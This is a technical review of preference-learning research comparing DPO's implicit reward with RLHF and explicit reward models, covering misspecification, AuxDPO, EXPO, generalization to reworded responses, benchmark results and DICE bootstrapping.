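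In Xing's example of uneven attention, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. If μ gives each item equal weight, and an item counts as winning half the time against itself, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 59%, so B gets the higher reward although most judges prefer A to it. If μ instead gives A and B 40% of the weight each and C 20%, A's average is 56% and B's is 54%. Chen and colleagues prove that for any set of preferences with an overall winner, some μ puts that winner first, and that this μ can be a natural one that favours better responses. Finding such a μ requires some knowledge of the preferences that the training is meant to discover.

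Sampling better responses more often can widen the gaps between the best responses and make the policy less varied. This effect can build up when developers train in rounds, using the latest policy as the source of the next comparisons and as the next reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy changes too much each round and is trained mostly on its own responses, it can collapse onto a few answers when preferences are strongly ordered, or oscillate without settling when they are cyclic. They find similar behaviour for DPO. When the policy oscillates, the same answer can gain reward in one round and lose it in the next even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

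## Does the identity hold for networks of limited capacity?

Theorem 1 in the DPO paper assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of weights, and changing a weight to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, so the network cannot represent some distributions.

For a given β and reference model, a network can express an implicit reward only if it can produce the optimal policy for that reward, so a limit on its policies also limits its rewards. A model with 8 billion parameters cannot express every reward function, because a reward function can score each response independently and even a single prompt has vastly more than 8 billion possible responses. When the true reward is outside the set a model can express, statisticians call the model misspecified.

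### The nearest reward depends on which pairs judges compared

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO learns when the network can't express the true reward. To isolate the effect of capacity, they assume that everything else is ideal. The judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, there are unlimited comparisons, and training finds the lowest possible loss. From the rewards the network can express, DPO then selects the one that minimizes

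Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(P\*(y beats y′ | x) ‖ P_r(y beats y′ | x))

Here P\* is the judges' true preference rate, P_r is the rate that the reward r predicts, and n is the number of times judges compared the pair. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the network can express. Pukdee and colleagues proved a similar result for judges who violate the Bradley–Terry model, whereas here the judges fit that model but the network can't express the true reward.

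If the network can express the true reward, every term in the sum can be zero, so the counts don't matter and DPO finds the same policy as perfect RLHF. Otherwise at least one predicted preference must be wrong, and the counts influence which one. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) presents DPO as sound for infinitely expressive models but unreliable for finite ones.

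Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so a₃ always lies halfway between the other two. In the true rewards, a₁ lies halfway. No value of θ can match all three pairs at once:

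| Pair | True gap | Gap in implicit reward | βθ needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ over a₃ | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| a₂ over a₁ | 1 | −2βθ | −0.5 |
| a₂ over a₃ | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, DPO sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 1/β. At β = 10, the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best response, a₂, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.97. The fall is small because β is large, and at β = 1 the expected reward would drop to 1.85.

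DPO favours a₁ over a₂ because of the mix of comparisons. If judges compare a₁ with a₂ as often as they compare a₂ with a₃, this starts once they compare a₁ with a₃ more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. More data of the same kind would not help, because the loss is already at its minimum. Infinite rewards from one-sided labels are not the cause, since the true preference rates are 73%, 73% and 88%.

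RLHF with the same one-parameter policy would not make this mistake if its reward model had learned the true reward. At θ = 0, the expected reward is 2 and the KL penalty is zero, so the optimum must score at least 2 after subtracting the penalty. Since the penalty is never negative, the expected reward at the optimum must also be at least 2. At β = 10, RLHF would set θ to about −0.05, for an expected reward of 2.02.

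### Adding the missing freedom

To repair DPO, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. Unrestricted offsets could fit the labels without the policy learning anything, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the policy RLHF chooses, at least for small movements away from the reference model.

In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between a₁ and a₂ and leaves a₃ almost unchanged. Adding the same bonus to a₁ and a₂, or any bonus to a₃, therefore does not lead RLHF to change θ. With offsets of this kind, AuxDPO can represent the true rewards 2, 3 and 1 as the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 from the policy and 2.5, 2.5 and 1 from the offsets. This matches every pair exactly, so βθ is −0.5 whatever the counts are.

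The table gives the results of Gopalan and colleagues' experiment, which correspond to β = 1. In the unbalanced data, 50 of the 60 comparisons were between a₁ and a₃. The balanced data had ten comparisons of each pair.

| Method | θ, unbalanced | Expected reward | θ, balanced | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.43 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 1.97 | −0.10 | 2.03 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 2.20 | −0.50 | 2.20 |

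AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction on both datasets, but the proof that it matches RLHF relies on an approximation for large β. At β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum is a θ of about −1, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moves θ only half the distance to that optimum.

### Explicit reward models can be misspecified too

An explicit reward model also has limited capacity and may be unable to express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO according to which network has too little capacity. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

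| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No, and both can express the same rewards | The methods tie |
| No | No, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either may do better |

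One example shows that both "may do worse" entries can occur. Two responses are equally good, a third is worthless, and the restriction forces the third's score to be halfway between the other two. If the restriction applies to the policy, DPO stays at its uniform starting point, because one good response's wins over the third push θ up exactly as much as the other's push it down. RLHF can make the worthless response rare when β is small, by favouring one good response over the other. If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, all three responses get the same score and RLHF learns nothing, while an unrestricted DPO policy reaches the optimum.

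Shi and colleagues also considered online DPO, which uses fresh responses from the policy. It can beat both other methods when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. But they also give a case where only the policy is limited and online DPO ends at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

It is hard to say which row of the table describes practice. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, and Shi and colleagues cite a project with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. They nevertheless argue that the policy is more likely to have too little capacity, because judging a finished answer can be simpler than writing one. A policy generates its first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities for that token must reflect how good the possible continuations are.

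Reinforcement learning can be misspecified too, because the network may be unable to represent its ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only record whether a response passes a check. As the KL penalty shrinks, the ideal policy becomes the reference model restricted to responses that pass. For some simple checks, no standard language model that writes one token at a time can match this policy, and the best policy the network can produce may be very different from it. When the ideal policy is unavailable, reinforcement learning picks the available policy that scores best on its objective, while DPO picks the one that best fits the comparisons.

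Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. When only one network was limited, the relative performance of reinforcement learning and online DPO matched the theory's predictions. When both were limited, a gap remained between the two methods, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

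### The policy may need more comparisons

Even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the functions they need, they may require different amounts of data to learn them. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. An explicit reward model can be fitted by searching for a solution that uses few features. The policy's log-ratio for the first token must also include the expected value of the second token under the reference model, which may depend on all d features.

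For a fixed level of error in this task, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to k log d for the reward model and to d for the policy. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, these are 92 and 10,000, before multiplying by constants that the theory does not specify. The result relies on a training method that favours sparse solutions. Standard reward-model training does not explicitly favour them, so the result shows a possible advantage of explicit models more than a typical one. Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment without such a method, training GPT-2 Large both ways on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons, and the explicit reward model did better when data were scarce.

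### Is the reparameterization at fault?

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to DPO even when the policy can be any distribution. They study a broad family of losses, including those of DPO and IPO, that compare two responses only through their probability ratios to the reference model. They prove that no loss in this family can reliably improve the policy where the reference model is poor while leaving it unchanged where the reference model is already ideal.

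Suppose two prompts have two possible responses each, and 75% of judges prefer one response to the other on each prompt. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 75% on the first prompt and 25% on the second. For Hu and colleagues, the ideal policy matches the judges, so only the probability on the second prompt needs correcting. At β = 1, DPO triples the odds of the preferred response on both prompts, which raises its probability from 25% to 50% on the second prompt but also from 75% to 90% on the first. At β = 0.5, DPO multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the probability to exactly 75% on the second prompt and to 96% on the first.

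Hu and colleagues also object to what happens as β approaches zero. They want the policy to approach the judges' distribution, but DPO's policy approaches one that always gives the top response. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO and IPO with a tiny β put all the probability on the first.

Their alternative, EXPO, has two versions. The regression version starts from the share p_θ = π_θ(y_w|x)/(π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)), which is the winner's part of the pair's total probability. With p_ref as the same share under the reference model and λ between 0 and 1, the loss is

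L = E[(p_θ − (λ p_ref + 1 − λ))²]

Averaged over the judges' labels, this pulls p_θ toward a weighted average of the reference model's share and the judges' preference rate. At λ = 0.5, p_θ rises from 25% to 50% on the poor prompt, as it does with DPO at β = 1, but stays at 75% on the good prompt. The other version adds log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) to a term that keeps the reference model's responses likely.

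The KL-penalized objective itself has the faults that Hu and colleagues trace to DPO's reparameterization. Perfect reinforcement learning on the true reward would also move the two prompts to 90% and 50%. Whether 90% is a fault depends on what the policy is for. Giving each answer as often as judges choose it preserves variety where tastes differ, but if a quarter of judges choose a wrong answer to a factual question, few users would want the model to give that answer a quarter of the time.

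The subtitle of the EXPO paper, "No Need for an Implicit Reward Model", is also slightly overstated. The expression log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π_θ(y|x) as the reward. EXPO therefore still has an implicit reward, but without the reference model, and this reward is again sensitive to length and exact wording, like other rewards based on the policy alone.

In a larger test, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback and scored it on AlpacaEval 2. They took the settings for DPO and IPO from the SimPO experiments.

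| Method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.33 | 4.04 |
| IPO | 11.16 | 13.31 |
| DPO | 14.62 | 16.71 |
| EXPO, regression version | 14.64 | 20.32 |

EXPO's advantage over DPO appears only after the correction for length. On Anthropic's dialogues, EXPO's responses were also slightly more varied. Among 25 responses to each prompt, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.33 to 0.35 for the two EXPO versions and 0.29 for DPO. These results support EXPO as a training method, but they don't test whether it preserves good behaviour on prompts that the reference model already handles well.

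Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response of every pair the higher probability, a condition that fails when the reference model gives the other response a much higher probability. The identity doesn't need this condition. In the example of responses A, B and C, the optimal policy gives B a higher probability than A although most judges prefer A, and DPO still reaches that policy. Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly, but this is the gap between reward accuracy and ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured, and it also occurs with perfect RLHF.

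### From three responses to billions of weights

A toy example is enough to refute a universal claim, and this one, with three responses, proves that DPO and RLHF can have different optima when the policy is restricted. It also proves that the DPO policy can be worse than the model it started from. It can't show how often this happens in language models or how much harm it does. One parameter for three responses is a severe restriction, and Gopalan and colleagues chose both the restriction and the mix of comparisons to produce the failure.

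The identity has a good defence when the network is large. Yang and colleagues expect only a small gap between what an overparameterized network can express and what the theory requires. The defence is strongest for the training pairs. The version of UltraFeedback that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 rows, or 680,000 responses if each row is a pair, so an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 10,000 parameters per response. It can probably fit almost any finite reward on those responses, in which case the projection leaves no error on the training data. The reward may still be wrong for other responses, but that error would come from how the network generalizes.

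Training choices impose limits beyond those of the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that DPO's derivation assumes unconstrained optimization, while developers routinely stop training early or penalize large weights. These constraints narrow the range of policies that training can reach and can obscure the connection with RLHF.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which they turned into pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. They trained each model on either part of the benchmark or UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change from the untrained model in ranking accuracy (how often the policy alone gave the better answer the higher score), not reward accuracy.

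| Model | Training data | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same benchmark | 57.1 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same benchmark | 39.6 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | UltraFeedback | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Same benchmark | 53.1 | 61.8 | 55.1 | 65.3 |
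| Qwen3 0.6B | UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. It also improved the models' written answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

These gains are substantial, but it is doubtful that they come from curing misspecification. The rule that keeps the offsets from changing the RLHF policy amounts to one equation for each trainable weight. With 8 billion equations and at most 680,000 offsets, the only exact solution is usually to set every offset to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. In practice, Gopalan and colleagues replace the rule with a penalty computed on each small batch and add a term that stops the offsets from vanishing. The offsets may instead help by absorbing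 some of the effect that individual labels would otherwise have on the weights.

Gopalan and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying how much of the network could learn. They trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the layers. On the benchmarks' own training data, they also tried training only the last layer, or only a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of added weights. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in these two most restricted settings, as the misspecification account predicts. But it also did better when every weight was trainable, where limited capacity should matter least.

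## Does the implicit reward judge new responses as well as an explicit reward model?

A network with enough capacity to avoid the mistakes that Gopalan and colleagues describe may still rank new responses badly. The functional reading of the slogan depends on how well the log-ratio ranks them.

### The same data, two kinds of reward

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or a dataset called Arena. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training source and on pairs from five other datasets.

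On test data from the same source as the training data, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the experiments. The gap was modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 8B models wrote the responses and GPT-4 supplied the labels. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

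This result is puzzling because the two kinds of model start from the same network and are trained on the same dataset with the same loss. They differ only in whether the reward comes from an added output layer or from token probabilities.

### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

One explanation for why the implicit reward does worse is that DPO has to learn to write answers, which can be harder than judging them, as Shi and colleagues noted when discussing capacity. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that generation is generally harder and that a network needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

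Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that the explanation fails, because the log-ratio can tell right answers from wrong ones even if the policy almost never writes a right one. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β) and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is now exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. The rescaling can only lower probabilities, so if C(x) is the set of correct responses to a prompt,

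π(C(x)|x) ≤ π_ref(C(x)|x) · exp(δ/β)

For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Ten vertices have about 3.6 million possible orderings. If the graph has a single Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of those orderings describe it, since the route can start at any of the ten vertices and run in either direction. A reference model that guesses at random produces one of these 20 about once in 181,000 attempts. With δ equal to β, the new policy's log-ratio ranks every pair correctly, but the policy succeeds only about once in 67,000 attempts.

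The factor exp(δ/β) can be very large. With a reward gap of 3 and β = 0.1, it is about 10 trillion, which makes the bound useless for a task like this one. The theorem shows that a policy can judge without being able to generate, but not whether ordinary training produces such a policy.

Razin and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of reward model on this task, using the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that formed such a cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that didn't. Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs perfectly. On new graphs, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%. But when the implicit model's policy had to write cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for graphs in its training set.

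Comparing this policy with the reference model shows that it can tell Hamiltonian cycles from non-cycles, even though its answers alone suggest it learned nothing about them. This is good evidence for the functional reading, because the implicit reward can be good even when the policy's answers are poor. It also means that the difficulty of generation can't by itself explain why implicit rewards often do worse.

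*Empirical Studies* offers a second explanation, which this experiment doesn't test. DPO works on token probabilities, and the softmax function that produces them makes each token's probability depend on the scores of all the other tokens in a large vocabulary. The paper proposes leaving the softmax out of the reward and reports that this makes the implicit reward model more effective. Razin and colleagues also trace the problem to individual tokens, but with a different argument.

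### How one update spreads to other responses

Razin and colleagues simplify the network to see how training on one pair changes the reward of an unrelated response. They hold its internal states fixed and train only the final layer. In an explicit model, this layer outputs the reward, while in an implicit model it consists of one vector per token, and these vectors turn an internal state into probabilities.

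After one small update on a pair with prompt x, the explicit reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

ηg · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

Here h is the internal state at the end of a response, η is the learning rate, g is the weight on the pair, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The reward of ȳ rises if its state has a larger inner product with the chosen response's state than with the rejected one's. The wording of ȳ matters only through its effect on that state. Language models tend to have similar states for texts with similar meanings, so the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response should rise too.

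The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the inner product of the states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here p₁ is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, and p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new token's place. The last term, s, measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap. Terms from the chosen response are added, and those from the rejected response are subtracted.

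Suppose that in both places the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.45 each and spreads the rest thinly. The overlap is then about 0.4. If the chosen and new responses both have "Yes", ρ is about 0.5. If the new response has "Sure" instead, ρ is about −0.5. Similar internal states therefore raise the reward of the same word and lower that of its synonym.

A one-token example shows how the implicit reward differs from an explicit reward model. The only training label is "Yes over No", β is 1, and the internal state is a single number that measures agreement. One update raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers the raw score of "No" by 0.5.

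| Response | State | Change in explicit reward | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| No | −1.0 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| Sure | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Never | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The explicit model now ranks "Sure" above "Never", although neither was in the training data. The implicit reward is the same for both, because the update changed only the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The other two words lost probability in equal proportion because the total must stay at 1.

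Theorem 2 in the paper extends this example to a whole training run. It assumes that the internal states stay fixed, that every training response is one token long, that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. Under gradient descent, both kinds reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs of single-token responses absent from training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every step, however well the internal states capture meaning.

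The explicit model's guarantee depends on those states. After enough training, the model correctly orders every new pair that a vector u orders correctly, where u is the shortest vector that scores the chosen response at least 1 higher than the rejected one in every training pair. If the states don't capture what distinguishes good responses from bad ones, the guaranteed accuracy may be no better than guessing.

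The theorem's assumptions make the implicit reward model fail more completely than it would in practice. In an ordinary DPO run, the model's internal states also change, which alters the relative probabilities of words outside the training data. A longer response also rarely consists entirely of tokens unseen in training. Razin and colleagues cite an earlier proof that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training, so the theorem is best read as identifying a weakness with new wording.

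### New wording and new subjects

To test for this weakness, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses agreeing with the statement, which they marked as chosen, and four disagreeing. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, this time updating all the weights, and tested them on paraphrases of the eight responses.

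| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

With an accuracy of 2%, the implicit reward ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs backwards, so raising the reward of one way of agreeing had lowered the reward of others relative to disagreement. The negative coefficients make this possible. But this is close to a worst case, because a network can fit eight fixed responses by learning a few words, and a larger dataset would make that harder.

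Razin and colleagues next used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its held-out pairs. They then tested a change of wording, using versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and a change of domain, using mathematics and code. In a second set, they trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, and used the mathematics questions in RewardBench for the change of wording and general chat and code for the change of domain.

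| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap was largest on new wording after training on mathematics, where the explicit model was nearly perfect and the implicit one was close to chance. On new domains after training on UltraFeedback, the implicit model was ten points better. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work. The two models tied on new domains after training on RewardMATH, but neither did much better than guessing.

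The explicit model also did better on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which Razin and colleagues suggest differ from the training data more in wording than in domain. Lin and colleagues had found that the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well on held-out data, although they averaged over three training sets and different base models. They had also searched for training settings, which led them to give DPO a lower learning rate and a second pass through the data. The size of the gap may therefore depend on how well each method is tuned.

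Two further checks support the explanation based on tokens. An explicit model scores only the final state, while the log-ratio also depends on the intermediate states, which might be misleading because they come before the response's full meaning is available. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on all the intermediate states. They also trained implicit models without a reference model. Neither the intermediate states nor the reference model accounted for the gap.

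They also studied a reward model whose reward is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Their main conclusions about explicit models also held for this type. A reward can therefore come from a token probability without having the implicit reward's weakness, which seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own words.

Besides accuracy, the size of the gap between a reward model's scores matters in reinforcement learning, because small gaps give a weaker training signal. Explicit models scored responses further apart than implicit ones did, even after Razin and colleagues adjusted for the overall scale of the rewards. On the held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones.

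### Two benchmarks with opposite results

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for implicit rewards. Many benchmarks pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. RM-Bench uses GPT-4o for nearly all its responses, and the rejected ones often contain a subtle error. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

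The table shows the average accuracy of explicit reward models and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 family, trained on the same four preference datasets.

| Training data | Explicit | Log-ratio | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The log-ratio was more accurate than the explicit models on all four datasets, by two to five points. Without the reference model, its accuracy fell below theirs, much as it had on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the reference model. The drop shows that the log-ratio needs the reference model, but it does not explain why the full log-ratio beats an explicit model, which does not use one.

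The choice of test questions may be a better explanation. Two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code, while much of the training data was general conversation. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did better in this situation. However, style also affects the log-ratio. Another DPO model, Tulu-2-DPO-13B, scored 86.9% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 37.7% when the incorrect one did.

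*RMGAP* gives the opposite result. The DPO model that trailed Skywork's explicit model there also did worse than an explicit model with the same backbone as its own, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM. The explicit model chose the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, against 55.4% for the DPO model's log-ratio. It chose the best of four 39.3% of the time, against 31.1% for the log-ratio and 25% for guessing. It was also more consistent when the same request was reworded. It led in all four domains, with the smallest gap in reasoning.

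Unlike RM-Bench, RMGAP tests whether a reward model can match a way of writing to a request. Its four responses to each task differ in features such as formality, technicality and length, and the prompt determines which one fits. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. For mathematics and code, RMGAP checks that the responses are correct, so a reward model can't succeed by spotting errors. A reward tied to particular words may be bad at matching the writing to the request.

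Length could also contribute. RMGAP sums the log-ratio over all tokens without correcting for length, and its most verbose responses are on average about twice as long as its most concise ones. An uncorrected sum can favour a long answer even when the prompt asks for a short one.

RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small errors, often in subjects far from its training data, while RMGAP tests sensitivity to style, so neither gives a general ranking of the two kinds of reward model. The RM-Bench comparison is better controlled, because its models share preference data as well as a starting point. But both kinds score low on it, and a lead of a few points near 55% is only a modest reason to prefer one over the other.

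### Training a policy on its own implicit reward

A reward model can be useful even if it isn't the most accurate in such comparisons. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used the log-ratio to produce new training data in a method called DICE. A DPO-trained policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and each response's score is its log-ratio minus a length penalty. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new preference pair. Another round of DPO then trains the policy on a mixture of new pairs and some of the original ones.

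The table compares DICE with two alternatives that also need no outside feedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Policy prompted to grade its own responses | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same starting policy as the judge both times. Labels from the policy's log-ratio led to better models than the grades it gave when prompted. Chen and colleagues suspect that the grades, which run from 0 to 5, were too coarse to separate good responses from slightly better ones.

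But much of the gain depends on the length penalty. Without it, the winning response in each new pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing one. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round on new pairs alone, the win rate was 18.9% with the penalty. With the raw log-ratio, it was 13.3%, barely above the starting model's. They also saw no further improvement after three rounds.

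Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained from the same base on the same data. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. A second explicit model, trained on 555,000 comparisons, agreed 65.6% of the time. They conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage when it judges its own policy's output.

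That conclusion needs some caution because the 500 pairs were sampled from the DICE dataset, which pairs the responses with the highest and lowest length-adjusted implicit rewards out of 16. The two responses in each pair therefore had unusually different implicit rewards. An explicit model might have done better on pairs selected using its own scores, or on randomly chosen pairs.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar procedure and got the opposite result. They gave Gemma-2B two further rounds of DPO, with labels from either an explicit or an implicit reward model. The win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's. Their prompts came from a different collection than the reward models' training data, whereas DICE reused prompts from the original training set. An implicit reward that transfers poorly to new prompts would therefore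 do worse in Lin and colleagues' experiment than in DICE.

The log-ratio can also be used for a less demanding task, selecting training pairs from a dataset that already has labels. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) keeps only the pairs for which the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by the least. DPO's updates would be largest on these pairs. In more than 67.5% of the paper's tests, models trained on the selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it.

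Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so pairs where the log-ratio contradicts the label come first. Some of these will be difficult pairs, and others may have bad labels. The method works because the log-ratio helps identify informative examples, even if it is wrong about which response is better. Its success is therefore weaker support for the functional reading than DICE's success is.

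### Scoring unfinished answers

Developers often want a reward for each step of a mathematical solution. A model that provides one, called a process reward model, usually needs labels for individual steps, which are expensive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train the log-ratio only on whole solutions and then use it to score each step. A step's score is the amount it adds to the running total of the log-ratio.

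The justification is an identity. Write q_t for the log-ratio of the first t steps, multiplied by β, and r(y) for the implicit reward of a complete response. Then

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over ways in which the reference model might finish the response. To see why, split the probability ratio of a complete response into a part for the first t steps and a part for the continuation. When we average the second part over the reference model's continuations, the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. Only the ratio for the first t steps is left.

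The running total is therefore a kind of average of the rewards still reachable. It lies between their ordinary average and their maximum, close to the average when β is large and close to the maximum when β is small. Because the identity holds for any policy and reference model whose log-ratio is well defined, it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the final reward, not that the final reward tracks correctness.

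The method worked well for choosing among complete solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained implicit reward models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used them to pick the best of many solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. The models beat a strong method that used automatically generated step labels, with less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding step labels to the implicit models did not improve them further.

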